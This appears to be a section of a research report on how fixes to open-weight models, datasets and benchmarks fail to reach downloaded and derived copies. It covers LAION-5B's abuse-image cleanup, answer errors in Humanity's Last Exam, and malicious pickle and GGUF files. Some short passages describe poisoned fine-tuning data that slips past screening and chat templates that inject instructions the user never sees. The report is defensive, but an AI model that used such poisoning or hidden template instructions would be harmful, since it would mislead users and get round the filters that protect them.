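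Someone who wants dangerous help from a model has no reason to install the corrected weights, and can keep the old version or get a copy from somebody else. Fixing a safety fault after release therefore reduces accidental harm much more than deliberate misuse.

Whether a publisher should leave the old weights online depends on why it replaced them. After an ordinary update such as V3.1-Terminus, it makes sense to keep them available, since some users will depend on an ability that got worse and researchers may want to repeat earlier tests. If the old weights have a serious safety fault, leaving them online makes it easier for users to avoid the correction. The publisher can then remove the download link and keep a private copy for researchers who need it.

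## How fixes reach downloaded copies and derived models

After a publisher uploads a correction, everyone who holds the old files has to replace their own copies. Tse and colleagues point out that an open-weight update works only if the developers who built on the model choose to adopt it, and nothing guarantees that they will. The 52,000 language models that Ajibode and colleagues traced came from only 299 base models, so a fault in a popular base model can keep causing the same failure in many products long after its publisher has corrected it.

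### From the publisher to the application

A correction may have to pass through several hands before it reaches the person who uses the model.

| Who holds a copy | What they have to do | How they may learn of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Direct user | Download the corrected files, or move a pin to the new commit | A notice on the model's page, the list of commits, or a message from the publisher if the download was gated |
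| Hosting company | Load the new files, test them and restart the service | The publisher's notice, direct contact with the publisher, or customers' complaints |
| Maker of a compressed copy | Compress the new weights, or insert the new template, and upload the result | By watching the original repository, or from users |
| Maker of a fine-tuned model | Copy the new template, or repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights | The same ways, if they still look after the model |
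| Application builder | Switch to a corrected copy, test the product and release an update | From whoever supplied their copy or service |

A correction spreads most easily through a hosting company. Once the company replaces its files, all its customers get the corrected model, much as they would from the operator of a closed model. But they have to wait for the company to do this, and many cannot see which commit it is running.

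People other than the publisher make most compressed copies of a model. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report that Hugging Face published in August, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, of which Qwen published 54. If Qwen found a fault and corrected all 54, other people would still have to fix the remaining 99.8%.

Some of these intermediaries have more downloads than the original developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that lmstudio-community, an account that offers converted copies of other developers' models, had 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Other people then build on the converted copies. The August report, which Constellation Research quotes, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derived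 models on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google. Someone who fine-tuned Unsloth's version of a model will probably look to Unsloth for a correction, and may never visit the original repository.

Fine-tuned models are the hardest to correct. Unless the fault is only in the template, the maker needs the original training examples, money for computing and a new round of tests. A student who published a model for a course may no longer be able to provide any of these. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that nothing ensures that derived models are evaluated before use, and that the gap between the tested model and the models in use widens with each generation.

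The publisher could warn makers of derived models directly if it knew who they were. Hugging Face lists a model's descendants, but only if their makers named the base model or the site can recognise it some other way. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights, or for hiding an identifying mark in the weights before release. Both can fail if someone tries to defeat them, although most makers of derived models have no reason to try. Even a complete list of descendants would cover only public repositories, not the companies that downloaded the files and run them privately.

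### How often software projects change their models

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied the last link in this chain. They collected 4,988 releases of 323 open-source Python projects that load open models, and used a program to list the models named in each release's code. They then compared each release with the next, starting with each project's first release that used a model, which gave 2,814 transitions.

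Models changed in 406 of these transitions (14.4%), while software libraries, the packages of ready-made code a project relies on, changed in 1,073 (38.1%). Models and libraries also differed in the kinds of change they went through.

| Type of change | Share of model changes | Share of library changes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removal | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacement with a different one | 3.1% | 0.3% |
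| Update to a new version | Not measured | 38.9% |

Suppose that every transition has a 14.4% chance of including a model change, whatever happened in earlier ones. The chance of no change in one transition is then 85.6%, and the chance of none in five is:

0.856 × 0.856 × 0.856 × 0.856 × 0.856 ≈ 0.46

About 46% of projects would therefore go through five transitions without changing any model. The other 54% would not necessarily have installed fixes, because most changes add something and leave the old model in place. An addition can be just a second place in the code that loads a model the project already uses. Developers also add models to test others. One project, for instance, added several multilingual models to check how it split up text in nine African languages. Gaps in testing explained about a third of the changes for which developers gave a reason.

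Replacements better indicate how often projects adopt fixes released under a new name, and they occurred in only 25 transitions, or 0.9%. By the same calculation, about 4% of projects would replace a model over five transitions. Many of those replacements would be unrelated to faults, since most of the replacements that developers explained were meant to save computing, time or storage.

The assumption of independence is probably optimistic too. Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed 451 separate lines of development, averaging about six transitions each, and 52% never changed a model. For six transitions, the formula predicts that 39% would never change. Some of the difference arises because the lines vary in length, but another reason may be that some projects change models often while others hardly ever do.

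These figures exclude fixes published under an existing name, because the program compared names. A project that loads the newest files can receive a corrected template without any change to its code. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 12% of projects pinned a revision, and found pinning similarly rare in their own sample. Small corrections, and mistakes such as the one that removed image support from GLM-5.3-Flash's template, may therefore reach many projects that the study counts as unchanged. A correction released under a new name, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, reaches a project only when a developer edits its code.

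The sample also leans towards well-run projects, because the researchers required regular and recent releases. Neglected projects probably change their models less often. On the other hand, the program missed models named in a separate configuration file or on the command line, so it may have overlooked some replacements.

The end user often has no way to learn about a change either. Developers mentioned only 38% of the model changes in writing, compared with 67% of a sample of library changes. They mostly did so in commit messages and discussions of proposed code, which few users read. Release notes made up 17% of the documents that mentioned a model change.

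### Downloads of old models

Download counts seem to confirm that people stay with old models. The AI Wire and theCUBE Research both report that 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. None of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. One small model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, although only about 5,000 users had marked it as a favourite.

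The earlier figure from Hugging Face (2026), which wrote in March that the 200 most downloaded models made up 49.6% of all downloads, needs correcting. Longpre and colleagues reported the same percentage for 2,875 models, chosen by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. The March article uses their research elsewhere and seems to have confused the weekly 200 with the total number of models.

Download counts are a poor measure of use, mainly because so many downloads are automated. Developers often test their software automatically after every change, and a test computer with no stored files may download the model each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, whose tests keep loading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses for real work. Download counts understate the use of large models, because a hosting company can download one once and serve it to a million people,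 and a business can copy it to all its offices without contacting Hugging Face again.

To reduce the first error, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. For many comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old. This second filter helps show which new models are popular, but the filtered data can't be used to find out how many people still depend on old ones, because the filter removes downloads by a hospital that has used the same model since 2022 as well as those by test computers.

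Someone who downloads a 2022 model today without pinning a version gets every correction its publisher has since made in that repository. Download counts suggest that software keeps requesting old models long after newer ones appear, but they cannot show how many people run files from before a particular fix, because the public counter combines all versions in a repository.

Timing may matter more than the totals. According to Hugging Face's March article, interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Microsoft took almost a month to merge the corrections to Phi-4. By then, many of a model's eventual users may already have downloaded it and stopped watching its page.

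### What derived models lose

Nobody has measured how often a warning about a fault passes from a model to its descendants. Licence terms offer a comparison because they too are passed on only if each maker repeats them. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined use restrictions, such as bans on surveillance or writing malware, across 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories as they stood in October 2025. They found 1,916 original models with such restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away, where each step is one alteration, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging.

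The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, 59% of descendants would still display one after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which terms applied. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. The most common reason the terms could not be worked out was that the maker had provided no usable licence information. The count includes models whose permissive licences openly contradict those of their ancestors, so identifiable terms do not show that the maker followed the rules.

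For comparison, the researchers followed strict licences through packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python libraries. On a scale from 0 to 1, average strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. A Python package normally lists the packages it needs in machine-readable form, so its users can look up the original, but the weights of a fine-tuned model contain no such list.

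Warnings about faults are probably passed on no more reliably than licence terms, though the comparison is imperfect. Some makers may drop a licence restriction on purpose because they want fewer limits on their model, whereas they have little reason to hide a repair. But every model page has a standard field for the licence and none for known faults in an ancestor.

Information about training data is even scarcer. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a finding that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models have their training datasets listed in the proper field. When someone cleans a faulty dataset, the owners of most models therefore can't easily tell whether the change affects them.

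Hugging Face could require uploaders to supply missing information. Xu and colleagues simulated several rules for models without a usable licence. Letting these models inherit their ancestors' terms made no difference until the platform applied the rule to more than half of them, because many have no ancestor with declared terms. Requiring every maker to declare a licence worked better. When this rule covered three-quarters of such models, outsiders could determine the terms of more than a fifth of descendants for about 20 steps on average, compared with fewer than seven now. A similar rule could require each maker to record the base model and its exact commit. The platform could then notify makers when the original changed, though they would still have to act on the notice.

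### Who has to act

Tse and colleagues want makers of derived models, hosting companies and application builders to each have their own risk-management procedures, because the original developer's controls do not come with the weights. The law so far places most duties on the original developer, and none of the rules below requires anyone to ensure that corrections reach existing copies.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and places it on the market. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from much of the required documentation if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

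The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of these models have to test them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections even if the licence is open. These duties come from the Act, although Tse and colleagues attribute them to the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a "voluntary tool" for meeting obligations under the Act. The Act also allows the Commission to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, the publisher could only take down its repository.

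Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a rough test based on whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Compression and ordinary fine-tuning use far less, so most makers of derived models would not count as providers. But computing is a weak guide to danger, because stripping out a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of the original amount.

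China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, addresses open models in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which it drew up under the guidance of the internet regulator and published in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. Their text attributes this to version 2.0, but their reference is to version 3.0.

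The framework is not binding law. In a television interview on 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators could still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. The interviewer noted that version 3.0 strengthens its provisions on open-source and supply-chain security and sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. A notice about users' responsibilities would help someone who downloads a model directly, but someone who uses an application built on a copy of a copy may never see it.

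Under common open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, the publisher provides the work "as is", without a warranty, and has no obligation to repair faults or announce them. A hosting company or consultancy can promise support in a separate contract, but only to its own customers.

A few licences put a duty on the user instead. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, under which the image model Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. A publisher would find this hard to enforce. The licence also contains the kind of use restrictions that Xu and colleagues found disappearing from derived models, and if the maker of a derived model drops the licence text, the requirement to update is lost too.

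Publishers can also stop issuing corrections, or release the next version on different terms. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that organisations relying on a series of other companies' models may reach a "dead end". They can keep the last version and train it further, but without the original data and training recipe they cannot rebuild it from a different mix of data.

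## Correcting and withdrawing datasets

A publisher can correct a dataset one record at a time, for example by deleting one photograph out of a billion and leaving the rest unchanged. Model weights cannot be corrected in such an isolated way. But like a correction to weights, the deletion does not reach copies that people have already downloaded or datasets they have built from them, and it does not change models already trained on the record.

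How much harm old copies of a dataset do depends on the fault. A few wrong captions among billions hardly change a model. An illegal photograph is a problem for the person in it and for everyone who stores it, even if nobody trains a model on it. One wrong answer in a test set can affect the score of every model tested on it.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B in 2022. It has 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image on the public web, a caption and automatic estimates, such as how likely the image is to be explicit. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them from the original websites. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of LAION-5B.

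In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. The researchers did not look at the images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from files to identify them. Any change to a file completely changes its cryptographic hash, but resizing an image leaves its perceptual hash similar. Thiel sent suspicious links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, then confirmed matches where it could.

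News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gives 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) adds that Thiel had examined about 32 million entries and considered 1,008 "a significant undercount". The entries he examined were roughly 0.5% of the dataset, though he had chosen those most likely to be a problem.

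In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said that about 30% of the links checked were dead. If abusive images had disappeared at the same rate, the original number would have been about 1.4 times (1 ÷ 0.7) the number found. Thiel guessed that it was two to five times the number found. People who downloaded the images in 2022 may therefore have illegal files that nobody can now find through the links.

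### Matching fingerprints

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) wrote that European data protection law required the material to be deleted immediately. It asked everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspected links, and complained that it had learned of the findings from the press. LAION's staff had known that such links might be present. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes LAION's lead engineer telling a researcher that the team had tried to remove them but there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

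Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that datasets of this kind have a public record of changes. An ordinary correction that deleted only the illegal links would therefore have given everyone a list of them.

LAION (2024) describes how it got around both this difficulty and the ban on viewing the images. In March 2023 it had computed cryptographic hashes for all the images in the dataset so that users could check that they had downloaded the originals, since the owner of a website can replace the image behind a link. In 2024 LAION compared these stored hashes with lists from three sources, without opening any links.

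| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports a total of 2,236, probably because some entries appeared on more than one list. LAION's total includes the 1,008 that outside bodies had confirmed.

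A random check would probably have missed all of them. The known links make up 2,236 of 5,850 million entries, or about 0.38 per million. The chance that a random sample of a million entries contains none is:

(1 − 0.00000038)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.68

The sample would therefore have only a 32% chance of containing at least one known link. An inspector would need to check about 7.8 million entries to have a 95% chance of finding one, and would still not know where the others were. Matching against a list finds every exact copy of the listed images, however rare the copies are.

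LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to such material known to its partners. This is reasonable for known material, since some of the links were dead. But the count would miss abusive images that nobody had reported, and resized copies of listed images, which would have different cryptographic hashes. LAION also infers that about 1,228 of the links (2,236 minus 1,008) were very likely dead, because Thiel had confirmed only 1,008 working ones. That inference is weak, because Thiel examined only a small part of the dataset and some of the other links may have been working.

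### Cleaning other people's copies

On 30 August 2024 LAION released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. Besides the 2,236 matches, the first version leaves out entries that combined a very high score for explicit content with suspicious words in the caption, about 65 million in all. The second also leaves out most other explicit material, about 176 million entries in all. People who want either version have to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

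The larger removals also made it safe to publish a correction for old copies. LAION suggests that holders compare their list of entries with the new one and delete every entry missing from the new list, along with any images downloaded from those entries. The comparison does not reveal which links are illegal, because LAION removed tens of millions of others with them.

Suppose a laboratory built its own training set from 10 million randomly chosen entries. If it compared that set with the first version, it would remove about 112,000 entries (1.1%), perhaps four of them known links to abuse images. It would lose very little useful data and would not have to download the other images again. This works only if the laboratory kept the links or original hashes, because resized images alone cannot be used for the comparison.

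The comparison also depends on people hearing about the correction and acting on it. *Multimodal datasets*, a 2021 critique of LAION's previous dataset, found that researchers had used several retracted datasets hundreds of times in published papers, months after their withdrawal. It therefore opposed retraction, which it argued did little about the underlying problems, and preferred a stricter licence. That is a good argument when the fault is bias or poor labelling, because researchers need the data to study the fault, but it does not justify continuing to distribute links to illegal images.

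*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked for continued use of MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's withdrawn collection of photographs of well-known people. An earlier study had found 21 GitHub projects that still used it, and a search in December 2022 found four. The lower number does not show that people had stopped using it, because the two searches may have used different methods and neither could count private copies.

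### Models trained on the old data

Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but wanted publishers to withdraw the "tainted models" next, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion with little filtering, was on Hugging Face until the day before the re-release, when the company Runway removed it in what it called a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was maintaining. A researcher had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available. Thiel had told Hendrix that probably thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and removing the original did not remove those.

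Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, which had funded LAION-5B's development, told Bloomberg it had filtered the data before training. An outsider cannot confirm from the finished weights that a filter caught everything.

Retraining on clean data might not solve the problem either. Thiel's report acknowledges that the illegal images did not necessarily have a drastic effect on what the models could produce, since a model can combine what it has learned about children and about adult sexual activity. The German research centre CISPA tested a broader remedy, removing all images of children from the training data, and found that it gives only limited protection and is easy to get around, according to pressetext's *Datensatzfilterung taugt nicht gegen CSAM* in July 2026. Cleaning LAION-5B keeps new users from downloading illegal photographs and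 reduces further harm to the people in them, but it does much less to prevent people from generating new illegal images.

Human Rights Watch reported that the dataset also included ordinary photographs of children without their consent. It found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, some with details that made them easy to identify. LAION received 399 links from the organisation and removed every match as a precaution, although it could confirm private information in only some of them. Human Rights Watch had reviewed fewer than 6,000 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset, and expects many more such photographs remain. It also noted that it could do this research only because the dataset was public. Companies' private training sets may contain similar photographs that outsiders cannot look for.

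### Re-LAION-5B since its release

Hugging Face has disabled at least two copies of the original that other people had uploaded. Its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, calls the old version "out of date", says it has legal issues and directs visitors to the cleaned one.

Re-LAION-5B was still available in spring 2026, when LAION's page for the English part of the stricter version showed 1,781 downloads in a month. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a new training set drawn from Re-LAION-5B.

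Some faults of the original remain. The same paper cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. The new dataset has 5.53 billion entries, about 320 million fewer than the original, so if the estimate is right, it still contains at least 380 million duplicates.

The child-protection check is also becoming outdated. LAION's file list for the stricter version gives July 2024 as the last update for all three parts, and the hash lists date from no later than that month. Images that child-protection organisations have identified since then may still be in the dataset. Keeping them out would require a new comparison every time the lists grow and a new release whenever there is a match.

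### Removal requests and reproducible research

People also ask publishers to remove lawful material, such as a private photograph or their own work. *LAION-5B* (2022) says they can ask LAION to delete the link or ask the website to delete the image, after which the link no longer leads to it. The paper describes the second route as automatic removal from the dataset, but people who have already downloaded the image still have it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that when someone found their medical records through the dataset, a member of the LAION team replied that the website was responsible because LAION was "not hosting any of these images". LAION's own files did not contain the images, but the reply left the patient to deal with a website that might never answer.

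BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, first published The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed program code, in 2022. Programmers can look up which of their repositories it contains and ask BigCode to leave them out of the next version. For example, version 1.2 excludes the code of people who had asked by 9 February 2023. The terms of use require everyone with a copy to update to the newest usable version.

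Letting programmers request the removal of their code is fairer than ignoring them, but it puts the burden on them. They have to learn that the dataset exists and make a request, and any model trained before the next version has already used their code. Other people may also have copied the code into their own repositories, which a request may not cover.

Removals make it harder to repeat an experiment. Suppose one team trains a model on version 1.1, and another repeats the work with version 1.2 and gets a lower score. The missing code or a difference in the training may be the reason. To find out, the second team needs version 1.1, including the code that its owners have withdrawn. But if BigCode leaves that version online, even as an old commit in the repository's history, anyone can still download the withdrawn code.

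In most cases the maintainer should honour a removal request and accept that others can repeat the work only approximately. Removing a small share of a huge training set will usually change the results little. The maintainer can help by recording how much data was removed in each version and publishing hashes of the old version's files, so that researchers can check their own copies without receiving any new data. Before deleting the old version, the maintainer can also train a small model on each version and report the difference.

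Researchers often cannot repeat earlier work exactly. About 30% of the checked links in LAION's dataset were dead by late 2023, so someone starting then could not have downloaded the same images as someone who started in 2022, although LAION describes the dataset as a basis for "fully reproducible" research.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The maintainer of a test set has to decide whether each official answer is right. Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025, has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, and AI companies often quote their models' scores on it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made it with nearly 1,000 contributors and offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that a question could be included only if leading models failed it. Human experts then reviewed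 the question, but they did not have to verify the full solution.

The entry rule favoured questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answered such a question correctly would appear to have failed. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. Then 190 of those 950 get through, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% before the human review begins.

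Three groups have since estimated how many questions are faulty. In *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, Ríos (2025) reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for reading scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 with its own AI agent and outside experts. The exam's makers ran their own audits. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole test for the Chinese company Alibaba.

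| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exam's makers | A sample of 200 from all subjects | Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers |
| The exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicted about 30%, supported 50% and left 20% open to interpretation |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 undecided |

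Much of the difference comes from how the checkers defined a fault. The makers let several reviewers and the question's author discuss each objection. When they counted every question that even one expert objected to, their figure rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work, so published papers may not support them. That may be true of some questions, but a test is a poor basis for comparing models if outsiders cannot check its answers.

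Alibaba's 1,143 revisions do not mean that 1,143 official answers were wrong. Many corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores. Zhai and colleagues report results by subject only for the 1,832 questions that did not pass their first check:

| Subject | Question sound | Official answer sound |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | More than 92% | 59.6% |
| Biology and medicine | More than 92% | 58.6% |
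| Chemistry | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Physics | 30.0% | Less than 30% |
| Engineering, humanities and other subjects | 22% to 27% | Less than 30% |

These figures leave out the 668 questions that passed, so they are not error rates for the whole exam. The figures for physics, engineering and the humanities are low mostly because the checkers could not settle many of the questions. The checkers could usually decide in mathematics, where they judged 36.8% of the official answers wrong, and in biology and medicine, where they judged 38.2% wrong.

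One medical question had a clear error. Its official answer placed the cause of a paralysed eye nerve in the wrong part of the brainstem, and experts changed it to the midbrain, which contains that nerve's control centre. Another revision is easier to dispute. The question is about a method in which one model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of drafts the second accepts when both are the same model. The official answer was slightly less than 100%, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is 100%, which is right in theory but ignores the rounding that the question's author seems to have had in mind.

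### What corrections do to older scores

Zhai and colleagues ran several models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions.

| Model | Original test | Revised test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42% | 48.2% | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95% | 46.8% | 7.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35% | 43.3% | 9.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90% | 36.4% | 11.50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.94% | 29.0% | 9.06 |

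The order of these five models did not change, but DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 15.5 points behind the leader to 11.8 points behind. So a reader cannot update an old score by adding a fixed number of points.

The results also give an estimate of what share of the questions had a revised wording or answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those questions and 9.95 points on the full test. If the revised questions account for all of the overall gain, they make up about 26% of the test (9.95 ÷ 38.04). The same calculation for the other models in the table gives 26% to 29%.

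Some of the improvement may be exaggerated. GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% of the revised questions correctly but only 43.3% of the whole test. Perhaps the revised questions were always easier and had entered the exam only because their official answers were wrong. But models also helped to check the answers and draft the repairs, so the new answers may favour those that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

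The work needed to correct an older score depends on what changed in the dataset. If the maintainer deletes a question, anyone with the results for each question can recalculate the total. If only the official answer changes, anyone with the model's saved answers can grade them again. If the wording changes, the model has to answer the question again, which may be impossible if it was a closed model that its operator has since withdrawn. A company that published only an overall percentage and saved no answers has to run the whole test again.

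*Humanity's Last Exam* handled its first large revision sensibly. After a public hunt for errors, its makers removed questions with confirmed errors and those that a web search could easily answer. On 3 April 2025 they finalised the test at 2,500 questions, and Scale AI moved the old results to a separate section called "HLE-preview". Scores on the two versions were similar, but readers could see which version each came from.

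That has since become harder. The Decoder reports that FutureHouse released a vetted selection of the chemistry and biology questions. Alibaba published its revised exam, and the exam's original makers planned a regularly updated edition called HLE-Rolling. A score labelled only "Humanity's Last Exam" could come from any of these versions. Corrections also matter more as models improve. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right would score about 85%. A model that scored much higher would have to be reproducing some of the errors, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training.

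### Faults that screening can miss

Checkers can save time by starting with the records most likely to contain errors. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points on a 100-point scale after experts repaired badly worded questions. Low confidence could help identify questions for experts to read first, but it would not reveal errors that the models share with the official answer.

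Both methods look for records that are faulty in themselves, but some harmful training data looks normal record by record. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) and *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) showed that harmful data can escape screening and still make a model misbehave.

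## Protecting the files and the sites that host them

A download can harm its user regardless of what the model has learned. Files in some formats can run code when opened, and a repository may contain other code that runs when the model or dataset loads. Users therefore have to trust whoever made the files and the site that delivers them, as well as the model's behaviour.

### File formats that can run code

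For years, developers usually saved their models with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and these instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file may therefore run an attacker's program before the model is even used.

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 to remove this danger. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), the file starts with the length of its header, then the header, which gives the name and number type of each block of weights. The rest is numbers, so there is no place for instructions. The loading program also refuses a file that contains anything beyond the blocks listed in its header, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*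 (2026).

GGUF, a format for compressed copies of models, also stores data rather than instructions for rebuilding it, but it is less strict. The chat template inside each file is code, and the programs that read the file ignore any unrelated data after the weights.

Pickle remains in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. *PickleBall* (2025), which also counted older repositories, found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising in March 2025. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GGUF repositories made up about 7% of public model repositories in November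 2026 (226,310 of 3,273,389).

Hugging Face offers a tool that converts pickle files to safetensors. But safetensors cannot store a model's structure or custom components, so some developers would also have to rewrite the code that loads their models. A restricted loader instead opens pickle files but allows only approved operations. These loaders also reject some harmless files. PickleBall, one such loader, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' own test.

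### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan and shows the result on the repository's page. Qin and colleagues found results for 8,859 of the files they studied. PickleScan had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

They then read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in images, and used an ordinary Python function that an attacker could also use. The "unsafe" label may work better on obscure uploads, since few malicious repositories reach 1,000 downloads a month before someone reports them. But a third of the files were marked "caution", and users who see a warning that often will probably learn to ignore it.

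Qin and colleagues compared three scanners on 715 files, nearly all of them harmless.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

None of the three scanners could open seven test files that ordinary machine-learning software would have loaded. ModelScan also read two test attacks but did not detect them. A scan that reports no problem may therefore have missed the dangerous part of the file.

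The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, follows the same loading steps as the real software without carrying out the risky ones. A language model then judges what those steps are for. In a test on 1,051 files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest. The researchers built both the scanner and the test, so DITTO may do worse against attacks they did not think of.

When attacks are rare, even a scanner with a small error rate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 9,544 pickle files were malicious and a scanner caught them all. At DITTO's error rate, it would also flag about 67 harmless files, so roughly one alarm in eight would be real. At PickleScan's rate, it would flag about 2,400 harmless files, and only one alarm in 240 would be real.

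Hugging Face also runs a general malware scan, but only on files smaller than 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). The weight files of GLM-5.3 average more than 5 gigabytes. Skipping them matters little because they are in safetensors format, but many GGUF files are just as large and are skipped too.

### Templates and loaders as code

Other files in a model repository can cause harm even if the weight file is harmless. In *The Program You Never Read*, Elliott (2026) points out that a chat template runs on every prompt, yet users almost never read it. A template can accidentally make the model's answers worse, and an attacker can use one to add instructions that the user never sees. A filter that checks the user's message will miss these instructions because the template adds them afterwards. The downloaded file can also contain a different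 template from the one shown on the repository's web page.

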